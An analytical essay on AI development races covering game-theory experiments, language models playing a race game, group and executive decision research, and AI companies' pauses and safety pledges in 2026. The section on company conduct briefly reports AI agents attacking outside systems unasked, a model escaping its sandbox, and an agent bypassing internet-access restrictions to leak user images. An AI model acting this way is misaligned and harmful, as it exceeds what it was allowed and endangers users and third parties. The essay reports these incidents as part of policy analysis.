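In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who always plays Safe against a rival who does the same earns 59 points. A player who plays Unsafe just once against that rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points. With a 10% chance of losing them all, that player earns about 99 on average. Fernández Domingos and Han recognise that this is why always playing Safe is not an equilibrium. In their analysis, safe play persists at 90% because a player who copies the rival's last move can retaliate.

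But retaliation comes a round late, and the race can end at any time from the fifth round. Suppose a player plays Safe for four rounds and Unsafe from the fifth onwards:

- There is a 20% chance that the race ends at once. The player then wins, with only an 18% chance of a setback.
- If the race continues, the rival can never catch up, because nobody can move faster than 1.5 steps a round.
- The risk of a setback grows as the race goes on, but the player still averages about 64 points over all possible lengths of the race, compared with 59 for restraint.

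No threat can prevent this, because once the player is ahead and always playing Unsafe, a rival can at most reduce the player's earnings from 2.4 to 2 points a round. So if players maximise their average points, joint restraint throughout the race is not an equilibrium at 90%. It is not an equilibrium at 60% or 10% either, because breaking away is even safer at those levels. In the two-strategy version of the game, restraint can be an equilibrium at 60% and 90% only because a player who wants to play Unsafe once has to play it in every round.

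Always playing Unsafe is a better prediction at the lower risks. A player who plays Safe even once against a rival who always plays Unsafe will lose the race and earn at most 16.6 points on average. At a maximum risk of 60%, matching the rival yields 27 points, so always playing Unsafe remains an equilibrium when every strategy is available, though there may be others. At 90%, matching yields only 7 points, so falling behind on purpose is better.

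The equilibrium share of Unsafe play at 90% is therefore above zero, but Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis cannot show how far above. The observed 56% might be above, below or close to that share. Their evidence that people race less than predicted at 60% is sounder, because constant racing is an equilibrium there.

Practice might change the result at any of the three levels, because participants had only one race in which to learn the value of a late break. A lead of half a step is worth 50 points more than a tie, much like a large bonus for undercutting in the traveller's dilemma. Players of that game often needed practice to reach the equilibrium.

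### What the game leaves out

Participants earned a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work, and the prize of 100 points was worth another £2. They were members of the public playing alone, with two minutes for each decision and no way to talk to their rival. After every round they could see their rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk, which is much more than AI companies usually know about each other.

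The largest difference from most race models is that the risk was private. In a setback the winner lost everything and the loser was unharmed, whereas a catastrophe in Gan's model also harms the loser. Shared risk could make players more or less careful. A player who was behind could no longer escape danger by losing, and might take more care. But a careful player would also be exposed to the rival's recklessness, and could decide that caution reduced the risk too little to justify slower progress.

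Every participant also had a rival and the same incentive to beat them. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the risk, so they could not measure how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. A group that developed the same technology without a rival, or shared the prize regardless of who finished first, would have provided a comparison. The Teesside project was also meant to cover sanctions for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements, but this experiment included none of them.

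### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Each model behaved much more uniformly than the human participants.

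Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly to the risk. It played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so at those two levels it was far closer to the four-strategy equilibrium than people were. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at all three levels. Neither of the two language models tested with three to five players raced steadily more as rivals were added, although most race models treat these larger races as more dangerous than two-player ones. That comparison is weak because Pham and colleagues ran only ten races in each condition and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

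It is unclear how well such models understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Telling a model to represent a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for human participants, and the models' choices in this game are weak evidence of what the people running AI companies would do.

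### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising is a board game in which people play government leaders and company executives while AI becomes more powerful. A group of academics has been developing it since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game uses cards and dice, takes four to five hours, and typically has four teams, which represent governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Unlike in the online experiment, players argue over decisions within their team and can negotiate with other teams.

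*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes recurring patterns in 43 games over four years. The companies usually raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. No race model or experiment described so far gives players that option. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

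These games are richer than the laboratory experiments but provide weaker evidence about how much people race. The findings draw on facilitators' experience, and some of the people who interpreted them also designed the game. A player who launches an attack or releases a dangerous system loses nothing outside the room, and may do it because it makes a better story. The designers' views about AI can also shape the result, because the designers decide which technologies the teams can develop and what happens when something goes wrong.

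The main problem is that the game has no fixed payoffs from which to calculate an equilibrium, and better records would not change that. When the companies race, they may be racing more than Nash equilibrium would predict, less, or exactly as much.

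## Whether companies and governments decide like experimental subjects

The fourth premise is that companies and states decide as experimental subjects do. Most subjects are individuals, often students, who play alone for small sums. In an AI race, executives, boards and cabinets make the decisions, for far higher stakes. Researchers have tested several of these differences separately. People who decide in groups usually race more than individuals, while chief executives race less than other people, so replacing students with real decision-makers could shift the forecast either way.

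### Groups

In a typical group experiment, three people talk over a decision, make one choice together and divide the winnings equally. Bornstein and Yaniv used this design in *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*. In that game, one side proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Groups offered less than individuals did, which put them closer to the equilibrium, where the proposer keeps almost everything.

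*Individual and Group Decisions in the Centipede Game* (Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer, 2002) compared groups with individuals in the centipede game. Groups took the money significantly earlier than individuals, although neither fully followed the equilibrium. This was true both when the pile of money grew with each pass and when it stayed the same size.

The pattern recurs in the trust game, where one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. In equilibrium, nobody sends anything. According to Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012), groups send and return less than individuals, so they gain less from cooperation. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) concludes from the laboratory evidence that standard game theory predicts groups' choices better than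 individuals'.

In *Beyond the Group Mind*, the psychologists Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals playing the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. They found that groups generally compete more with each other than individuals do. They attribute this to greater fear, because groups expect the other side to exploit them, and greater greed, because members encourage each other to put the group's own gain first.

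*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) describes an experiment that separated fear from greed as motives for competing. In a stag hunt, only fear gives a player a reason to race, because a player who trusts its rival does better by holding back. In Chicken, where mutual aggression is each player's worst outcome, only greed does. Groups were more competitive than individuals in both games, by similar amounts, and the difference was significantly larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where both motives apply. On this evidence, groups would race more than individuals whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

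In contests, the same tendency towards equilibrium can mean less racing. Sheremeta and Zhang found that groups overspent less than individuals in Tullock's contest. In a study of six coordination games, groups also coordinated more efficiently than individuals. But Kugler and colleagues cite two auction experiments in which groups overbid more than individuals, and a third experiment in which groups were more likely to keep funding a failing project. The experiment closest to a shared danger may be one on a common resource. Groups managed the resource more patiently than individuals when they had it to themselves, but competed harder for it when others could use it too.

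### Who speaks for the group

Each of these groups consisted of about three strangers with identical payoffs. An AI company's investors, staff and directors want different things, so its choice depends on whose view prevails. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Morgan and Tindale, one member who wanted to defect was enough to make the group defect more than half the time.

The way a group makes decisions can make it more competitive even if its members are no different from anyone else. Suppose 30% of people want to defect, a lone defector sways a group of three half the time, and two or three defectors always get their way. The group then defects 44% of the time, compared with 22% under strict majority voting. A company might therefore race more than its managers would individually if any senior manager could overrule a delay, and less if any of them could veto a release.

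Anonymity matters as well. Experiments in which players simply decide how much money to give someone else have had mixed results. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found groups less generous than individuals, whereas Cason and Mui found them more generous. One possible reason, reported by Kugler and colleagues, is that Cason and Mui called each group to the front of the room to be paid, so everyone could see who its members were. The heads of AI companies and governments are known by name, so they may feel more pressure from being watched than members of an anonymous group, at least over decisions that become public.

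### Chief executives

Expertise in games is a poor predictor of how people play them, since game theorists made high claims in the traveller's dilemma and two groups of chess players behaved in opposite ways in the centipede game. Experience of running a company might matter more. Holm, Nee and Opper tested this in *Strategic decisions* (2019) by comparing 200 chief executives of private firms in Shanghai and Wenzhou with 200 other residents of similar age, sex and education.

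Each participant played a prisoner's dilemma once, for money. If both players cooperated, they got 250 yuan each, and if both defected, they got 100 each. If only one defected, the defector got 400 and the other player got 50. Participants also played Chicken, where two players who chose Hawk got nothing and two who chose Dove got 300 each. If one chose Hawk and the other Dove, the Hawk player got 600 and the Dove player got 150.

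| | Chief executives | Control group | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defected in the prisoner's dilemma** | 42% | 56% | 100% |
| **Share of others they expected to defect** | 47% | 55% | 100% |
| **Chose Hawk in Chicken** | 53% | 72% | 67% |
| **Chance that both players choose Hawk** | 28% | 51% | 44% |

The executives were further from Nash equilibrium than the control group in both games, but closer to it in a third game, where players wanted to coordinate but disagreed about how. They were less aggressive than the control group in all three, and equilibrium explains little of that difference. With 42% of executives defecting, a defector earned 274 yuan on average and a cooperator 166. Each cooperator therefore gave up about $17, so self-interest does not explain their cooperation either.

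The executives knew they were playing against another executive, whereas the control group knew only that the other player was a Chinese citizen. This difference does not seem to explain the result, because 43 members of the control group turned out to be chief executives themselves, and they differed from the rest of that group in the same way.

The results of smaller studies are mostly similar. Holm and colleagues list experiments in which 76 chief executives from the coffee industry were more trusting and more trustworthy than students, and managers from a pharmaceutical company cooperated more in a team task. In a minimum-effort game, 19 executive MBA students recovered from coordination failure better than undergraduates did. But in a survey, 700 Chinese chief executives were more trusting and more willing to compete than other people.

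Experience in business therefore seems to favour restraint, but not nearly enough. If two of these executives played the prisoner's dilemma, there would be a 66% chance that at least one of them defected, and one reckless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The executives also ran manufacturing firms, often ones they had founded, and made their decisions alone. Nobody has shown that the difference persists when executives have to persuade a board.

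### Policy elites

Experienced policymakers also depart further from equilibrium than students do, but not in a direction that makes a race less likely. *Role of self interest in elite bargaining*, by LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), reports an ultimatum game with 102 people who had an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The players included top officials in the US cabinet and strategists at major American corporations, according to UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*. Each made one offer and played once as the responder, knowing that the other players had similar experience.

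The elites were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers, although in equilibrium responders accept any positive amount. The most experienced elites demanded the most. Elites also offered each other more equal shares, perhaps out of generosity or because they expected low offers to be rejected.

This stubbornness could make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Suppose a common limit on AI development would gain two states a total of 100, and the leading state proposes terms that give itself 80. A rival that cared only about its own gain would accept the remaining 20. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth* reports that responders in ordinary experiments reject offers of 20% or less more than half the time. If experienced negotiators are even less willing to accept such terms, a lopsided proposal will probably leave both states racing, although a fair one should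 have a good chance of being accepted.

Other research suggests that elites are much like everyone else, or more selfish. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments on both ordinary citizens and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Most gave people different versions of a scenario to see how their answers changed. The effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public in only 19 of 162 comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests.

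Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the basic finding but doubted how much it proves. A scenario that has no effect on anybody will affect elites and the public equally. The two groups differed in 19 of the 30 cases where the scenario clearly affected elites. That figure is probably too high, because selecting cases with a large measured effect on elites also selects cases where chance inflated it. But half of the comparisons had 50 or fewer elites, so some real differences may have gone undetected. These studies compare how the two groups respond to a change in a scenario, not how often either would cooperate in a game.

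Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans* reports a study in which affluent subjects more often acted from self-interest, and elites, including Yale Law School students, cared more about efficiency than equality. In a prisoner's dilemma, self-interest favours racing, but caring about efficiency favours restraint because joint restraint gives the highest total payoff. This evidence therefore gives no general reason to expect governments to race less than students would.

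### Stakes, practice and communication

No experiment comes close to the stakes of an AI race. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but increases the loss from each mistake. In the logit model of the prisoner's dilemma, players make a mistake less often the more they lose by it, so quadrupling the payoffs would raise Unsafe play from 87% to more than 99.9%. Real players react less sharply. When McKelvey and Palfrey quadrupled the payoffs in their four-move centipede game, the share of games that ended within two moves rose from 43% to 52%.

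Larger stakes therefore seem to push people modestly towards equilibrium, which means more racing in a prisoner's dilemma but should mean more restraint where restraint is the only equilibrium. Unlike a general increase in stakes, a larger catastrophe makes the danger worse relative to the prize, so it can change which game the developers are playing.

People also move closer to equilibrium with practice, and groups do so faster than individuals. Kocher and Sutter showed this with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fraction of the average, usually two thirds, wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. Groups and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, but groups chose lower ones in each of the next three. In a different game, Cooper and Kagel found that groups could apply what they had learned when the payoffs changed,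 but individuals could not. A company might likewise carry habits from ordinary product competition into a race to AGI that happens only once.

Practice can increase or reduce racing, depending on how long players expect the game to continue. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, experience reduced cooperation when another round was unlikely and increased it when another round was very likely. Companies that expect to compete for many years could learn restraint, while those that expect the competition to end soon would learn to race.

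Communication reduces racing between individuals more clearly than any other factor. It can bring players to the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, and in a prisoner's dilemma it moves them away from the equilibrium of mutual defection. However, Kugler and colleagues report that it works less well between groups, because groups distrust what the other side says. In the experiment that compared the prisoner's dilemma with Chicken and the stag hunt, free discussion beforehand greatly widened the gap between groups and individuals. Predictions of what talks between AI companies could achieve would probably be too optimistic if they were based on results from individuals.

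Companies and states can reduce this problem by choosing who negotiates for them. Conversable Economist points out that many business and political negotiations rely on a lead negotiator, and that good negotiators often form a bond with the other side that helps them compromise. The negotiator's own board or government still has to accept the result.

### Market selection

Economists have a reason to expect firms to play Nash equilibrium even if people do not. Holm and colleagues set out the argument that competition should weed out chief executives who choose badly, leaving those who make the best replies to each other. This could happen even if no executive reasons correctly, because firms that happen to make profitable choices grow while the others shrink or fail.

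Selection of this kind needs many firms, repeated tests and time. If cautious firms lost a tenth of their size relative to reckless ones every year, they would take between six and seven years to fall to half their relative size. In the 18-month race in Gan's model, they would lose only about 15%. A handful of companies in a single race could therefore keep an unprofitable safety policy until the race ended, provided their investors kept funding it.

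The behaviour of the Chinese executives also shows little sign of selection. All their firms had survived for at least three years, yet the executives cooperated more than other people, and Holm and colleagues found no association between how competitive a firm's market was and how its chief executive played. Markets may reward people who can cooperate with suppliers and partners over many years. Willingness to cooperate with a direct rival when competing for a decisive prize could be much rarer, and the experiment did not test for it.

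Selection could have a larger effect before the race than during it. Investors decide which developers can afford to compete, and a company that reaches the front has usually moved fast to get there. The leading developers may therefore be unusually keen to race, even if no cautious company goes bankrupt during the race.

Even where selection operates, it may not favour the choices that maximise long-run profit. A developer that runs a 5% risk of disaster each year has a 77% chance of going five years without one. In the meantime it looks more successful than its careful rivals, and attracts money and imitators. If the eventual disaster destroys the careful firms too, they never profit from their caution. Selection would then increase racing even where Nash equilibrium predicts restraint.

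States face even less pressure of this kind. Voters can remove a government, but they judge it on many things besides AI, and a state rarely disappears because it chose badly in one technological race.

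## What AI companies have done

AI companies' conduct is more direct evidence about racing than any experiment with students or chief executives from other industries. But unlike experimenters, who know the payoffs, outsiders can only guess what a company expects to gain or lose by slowing down.

### What would count as evidence

The most informative observation is how a company reacts when a rival visibly slows down or speeds up, because three kinds of behaviour would produce different reactions.

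| | Rival slows down | Rival speeds up | Common rule on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional racing** | Stays at full speed | Stays at full speed | Accepts, if a joint race is worse than joint restraint |
| **Conditional restraint** | Slows down | Speeds up | Accepts |
| **Competition beyond self-interest** | Presses on, even if slowing down would pay more | Spends more than the prize can justify | May refuse, because it wants to win |

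In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Nash equilibrium predicts that companies will race whatever their rivals do. In contest experiments, many subjects competed even more than self-interest would justify. A company might also slow down before its rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can change speed at any time, a self-interested leader at the safety threshold slows down even against a rival that always races, if the hazard is high enough, so slowing down alone can be an equilibrium strategy.

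Support for a common rule is weak evidence of how a company would act without one, because a company that would race and one that would match a rival's restraint can both want the rule. Actions are better evidence if the company gives something up by taking them. For example, a company gives up nothing by postponing a model it could not have finished on time.

### Statements about slowing down

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if everyone paused. The question was hypothetical, so their answers did not commit them to anything. Fudenberg and Koh take the answers to suggest that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too.

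In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for improving AI more slowly. AI had begun to speed up AI research itself, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that every leading company let in outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

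His rivals replied within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed soon afterwards, and Hassabis endorsed the general direction that evening. In Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt, players usually cooperated when both made announcements, so statements like these could help the companies cooperate if AI development is also a stag hunt.

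The speed of the replies does not show that the companies were responding to each other. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. The companies had all seen the same security incidents and faced legislators who wanted to act before the November elections. Companies that respond to the same events and political pressure will change course together even if none of them cares what the others do.

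David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei had already argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because otherwise projects there would overtake them.

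Antitrust law also hinders agreements between rivals. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. The European Union can't offer an equivalent because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The companies' failure to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI is therefore weak evidence that they don't want one.

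### Limited releases and pauses

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic presumably gave up some revenue for two months, but restricting access to a model doesn't limit how fast the company develops the next one.

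OpenAI has interrupted development. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models. In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September. It is unclear whether these were the same pause. OpenAI said the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). The company also said it increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to the same standards.

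OpenAI attributed the September pause to its own need for safety and security work, not to a rival's actions. A second report on the same site, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), cites TechCrunch's account that the pause followed a series of incidents. In one, an agent exploited a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and leaked users' images. After such failures, even a company that cares only about profit might pause to avoid lawsuits or regulation. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and in September it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because of heavy use of its Astra model. A company with such a shortage may lose less by pausing training, since it can use the chips to serve customers.

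On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

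Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calculates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects his model slightly underestimates the postponement. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the model it eventually trains should benefit from better methods. If this recovers most of the lost time, Anthropic loses less than six weeks of its lead. Lifland's figure leaves out the value of better security, which could be the delay's main benefit.

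Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. By his estimates, the waiting period matters more than the first measure, though it has received less attention.

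Some observers doubt that the delay is a sacrifice. In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. To settle the question, outsiders would need to see Anthropic's schedule from before it decided on the delay.

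About five hours after Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the essay that disclosed the September pause. They called on AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that shared standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind, but did not say who would enforce the limits. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* stresses how hard it will be to get all the leading developers to agree.

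After Anthropic's delay, OpenAI made a proposal and reminded people of its own earlier pause. Even the proposal may not have been a response to the delay, because Altman and Brockman had probably been working on a long essay for more than five hours. Rivals had less than a week to react to the delay before early December, which was too little time to show whether they would also slow down.

### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

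The closest thing to conditional cooperation on record is the companies' treatment of outside evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them the same kind of access as employees. Altman promised the same within hours, in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Both companies have acted on this. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had such access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

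Matching a rival on evaluators is much cheaper than matching it on speed, and may simply be good business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic encourages such imitation, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. If OpenAI copied Anthropic to avoid losing staff, it was making its best reply in an ordinary competition for talent.

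Evaluators could still make a slowdown easier by revealing what rivals are developing in private, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. David Karpf doubts that evaluators will be independent enough (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that AI evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate. He compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

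On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
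- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and it sets no limit on speed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

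A company could follow all four layers and still develop AI as fast as it can, so signing is weak evidence that it is willing to slow down. The Accord also does not remove the contest for a commercial prize, which causes most of the racing in Gan's model. The regular meetings may matter more than the controls if rivals can use them to negotiate a common pace.

### Spending, speed and safety testing

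The companies' spending looks much more like a race. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

Whether the companies are spending more than self-interest can justify depends on the value of what they hope to win. In Tullock's contest with four equal players, total spending in equilibrium is three quarters of the prize, so $740 billion would be the equilibrium total for a prize of about $990 billion. If the companies were overspending by 61%, as groups of four did in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the prize would be about $610 billion. Nobody can estimate the value of leading in AI precisely enough to tell whether the companies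 are overspending. The contest is also a rough model of spending on data centres, which can earn money from customers whichever company leads.

Development has also accelerated. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's main internal measure of how well its models predict text improved more in 2026 than in roughly the previous three years combined, although outsiders can't verify the figures. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September and moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, despite its pause.

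AI tools now make the same researchers more productive, so a company's progress can speed up without any decision to race harder. But a company that wanted to keep a steady pace would have had to hold back some of that extra productivity, and a six-week delay offsets only a small part of a doubling in speed.

Evidence also suggests that competition has weakened safety work. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story broke on the day OpenAI signed the Accord, during Altman's keynote at a conference where the company was launching more autonomous products.

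Some companies have written their rivals' behaviour into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had built or released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that such unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

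These changes are better evidence of conditional restraint than the statements about pausing, because they affect what the companies may do. But a self-interested company would also make them if it thought its own caution could no longer prevent a disaster. The changes also show a drawback of conditional restraint, which is that one careless developer gives all the others a reason to take less care.

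### Who gains from a slowdown

Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. In September, Karpf argued that Anthropic was winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it. A general slowdown helps a leader keep its lead, and rules that require everyone to adopt Anthropic's existing practices would cost its rivals more. Karpf added that Anthropic was not worried enough to postpone its stock market listing. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

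Amodei writes in the second essay that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act in line with its mission. He admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the Race to the Top, and that this draws others into both races.

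Both sides could be right about the facts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a large enough advantage takes more care because it can do so and still win, and Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment found weak evidence that leaders chose Unsafe less. A leader can therefore gain from a slowdown and still make everyone safer by proposing one. This kind of self-interest explains OpenAI's pause less well if, as Karpf believes, OpenAI was behind.

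Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. Many things move a newly listed share, so this doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but the rise weakens the case that Anthropic made a large commercial sacrifice. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, which Altman said would leave it freer to make safety decisions, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

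### Why the same conduct fits several explanations

Outsiders can learn little from Anthropic's six-week delay because they don't know the payoffs. If Anthropic thinks the danger is severe, it may benefit from slowing down whatever its rivals do. If it thinks the danger is moderate, it may benefit only if others follow, and it delayed in the hope that they would. A self-interested company could delay for either reason in a Nash equilibrium. The delay departs from equilibrium only if Anthropic expected to lose by it and went ahead anyway.

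Conditional statements are just as ambiguous. Hassabis's answer at Davos could come from a firm that faces a high hazard in *Racing to Ruin* and cares only about its own profits, or from a firm willing to return a rival's restraint even when that left it worse off.

Even a company that puts safety above profit might refuse to stop alone. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that Anthropic sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. On those estimates, stopping while the others carried on would make a good outcome less likely, so Anthropic would keep building, just as a company that simply wanted to win would.

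The record is also a biased sample. Companies announce their pauses more readily than their shortcuts, which tend to come out through leaks and news reports. There are only a few leading developers, and most of their restraint occurred during a few months when the same incidents put pressure on all of them.

Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027, and Amodei has said it will wait longer if its safety work is not good enough by then. If a rival launches a much stronger model first and Anthropic still extends the delay, its restraint will be hard to describe as conditional. If it starts early, that would fit both conditional restraint and ordinary commercial calculation. To tell these two explanations apart, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic's managers expected to lose from each choice. Evaluators with employee-like access might see such forecasts, but the companies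 have let them in to check safety, not to audit commercial strategy.

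## What states have done

Older rivalries between states are easier to interpret than AI companies' pauses. Archives have opened and officials have written memoirs, so historians can often compare what a government believed about its rival with what the rival was doing.

### How often rivals race

In the best-known model of an arms race, by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, each country spends more on its military when its rival does, and only the cost holds it back. Suppose each country answers every extra dollar of its rival's spending with 50 cents of its own. If one adds $10 billion for unrelated reasons, the two keep responding to each other until it has added about $13 billion in total and its rival about $7 billion. If each answered with more than a dollar, spending would rise without limit.

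Most serious disputes involving great powers have not followed an arms race. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) counts a race before 28 of 99 such disputes since 1816. In a 1983 reply, Paul Diehl counted a race only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8% a year over the previous three years, and he found races before 12 of 86 disputes. These states were already close to war, so the share of all rivals that raced was probably lower.

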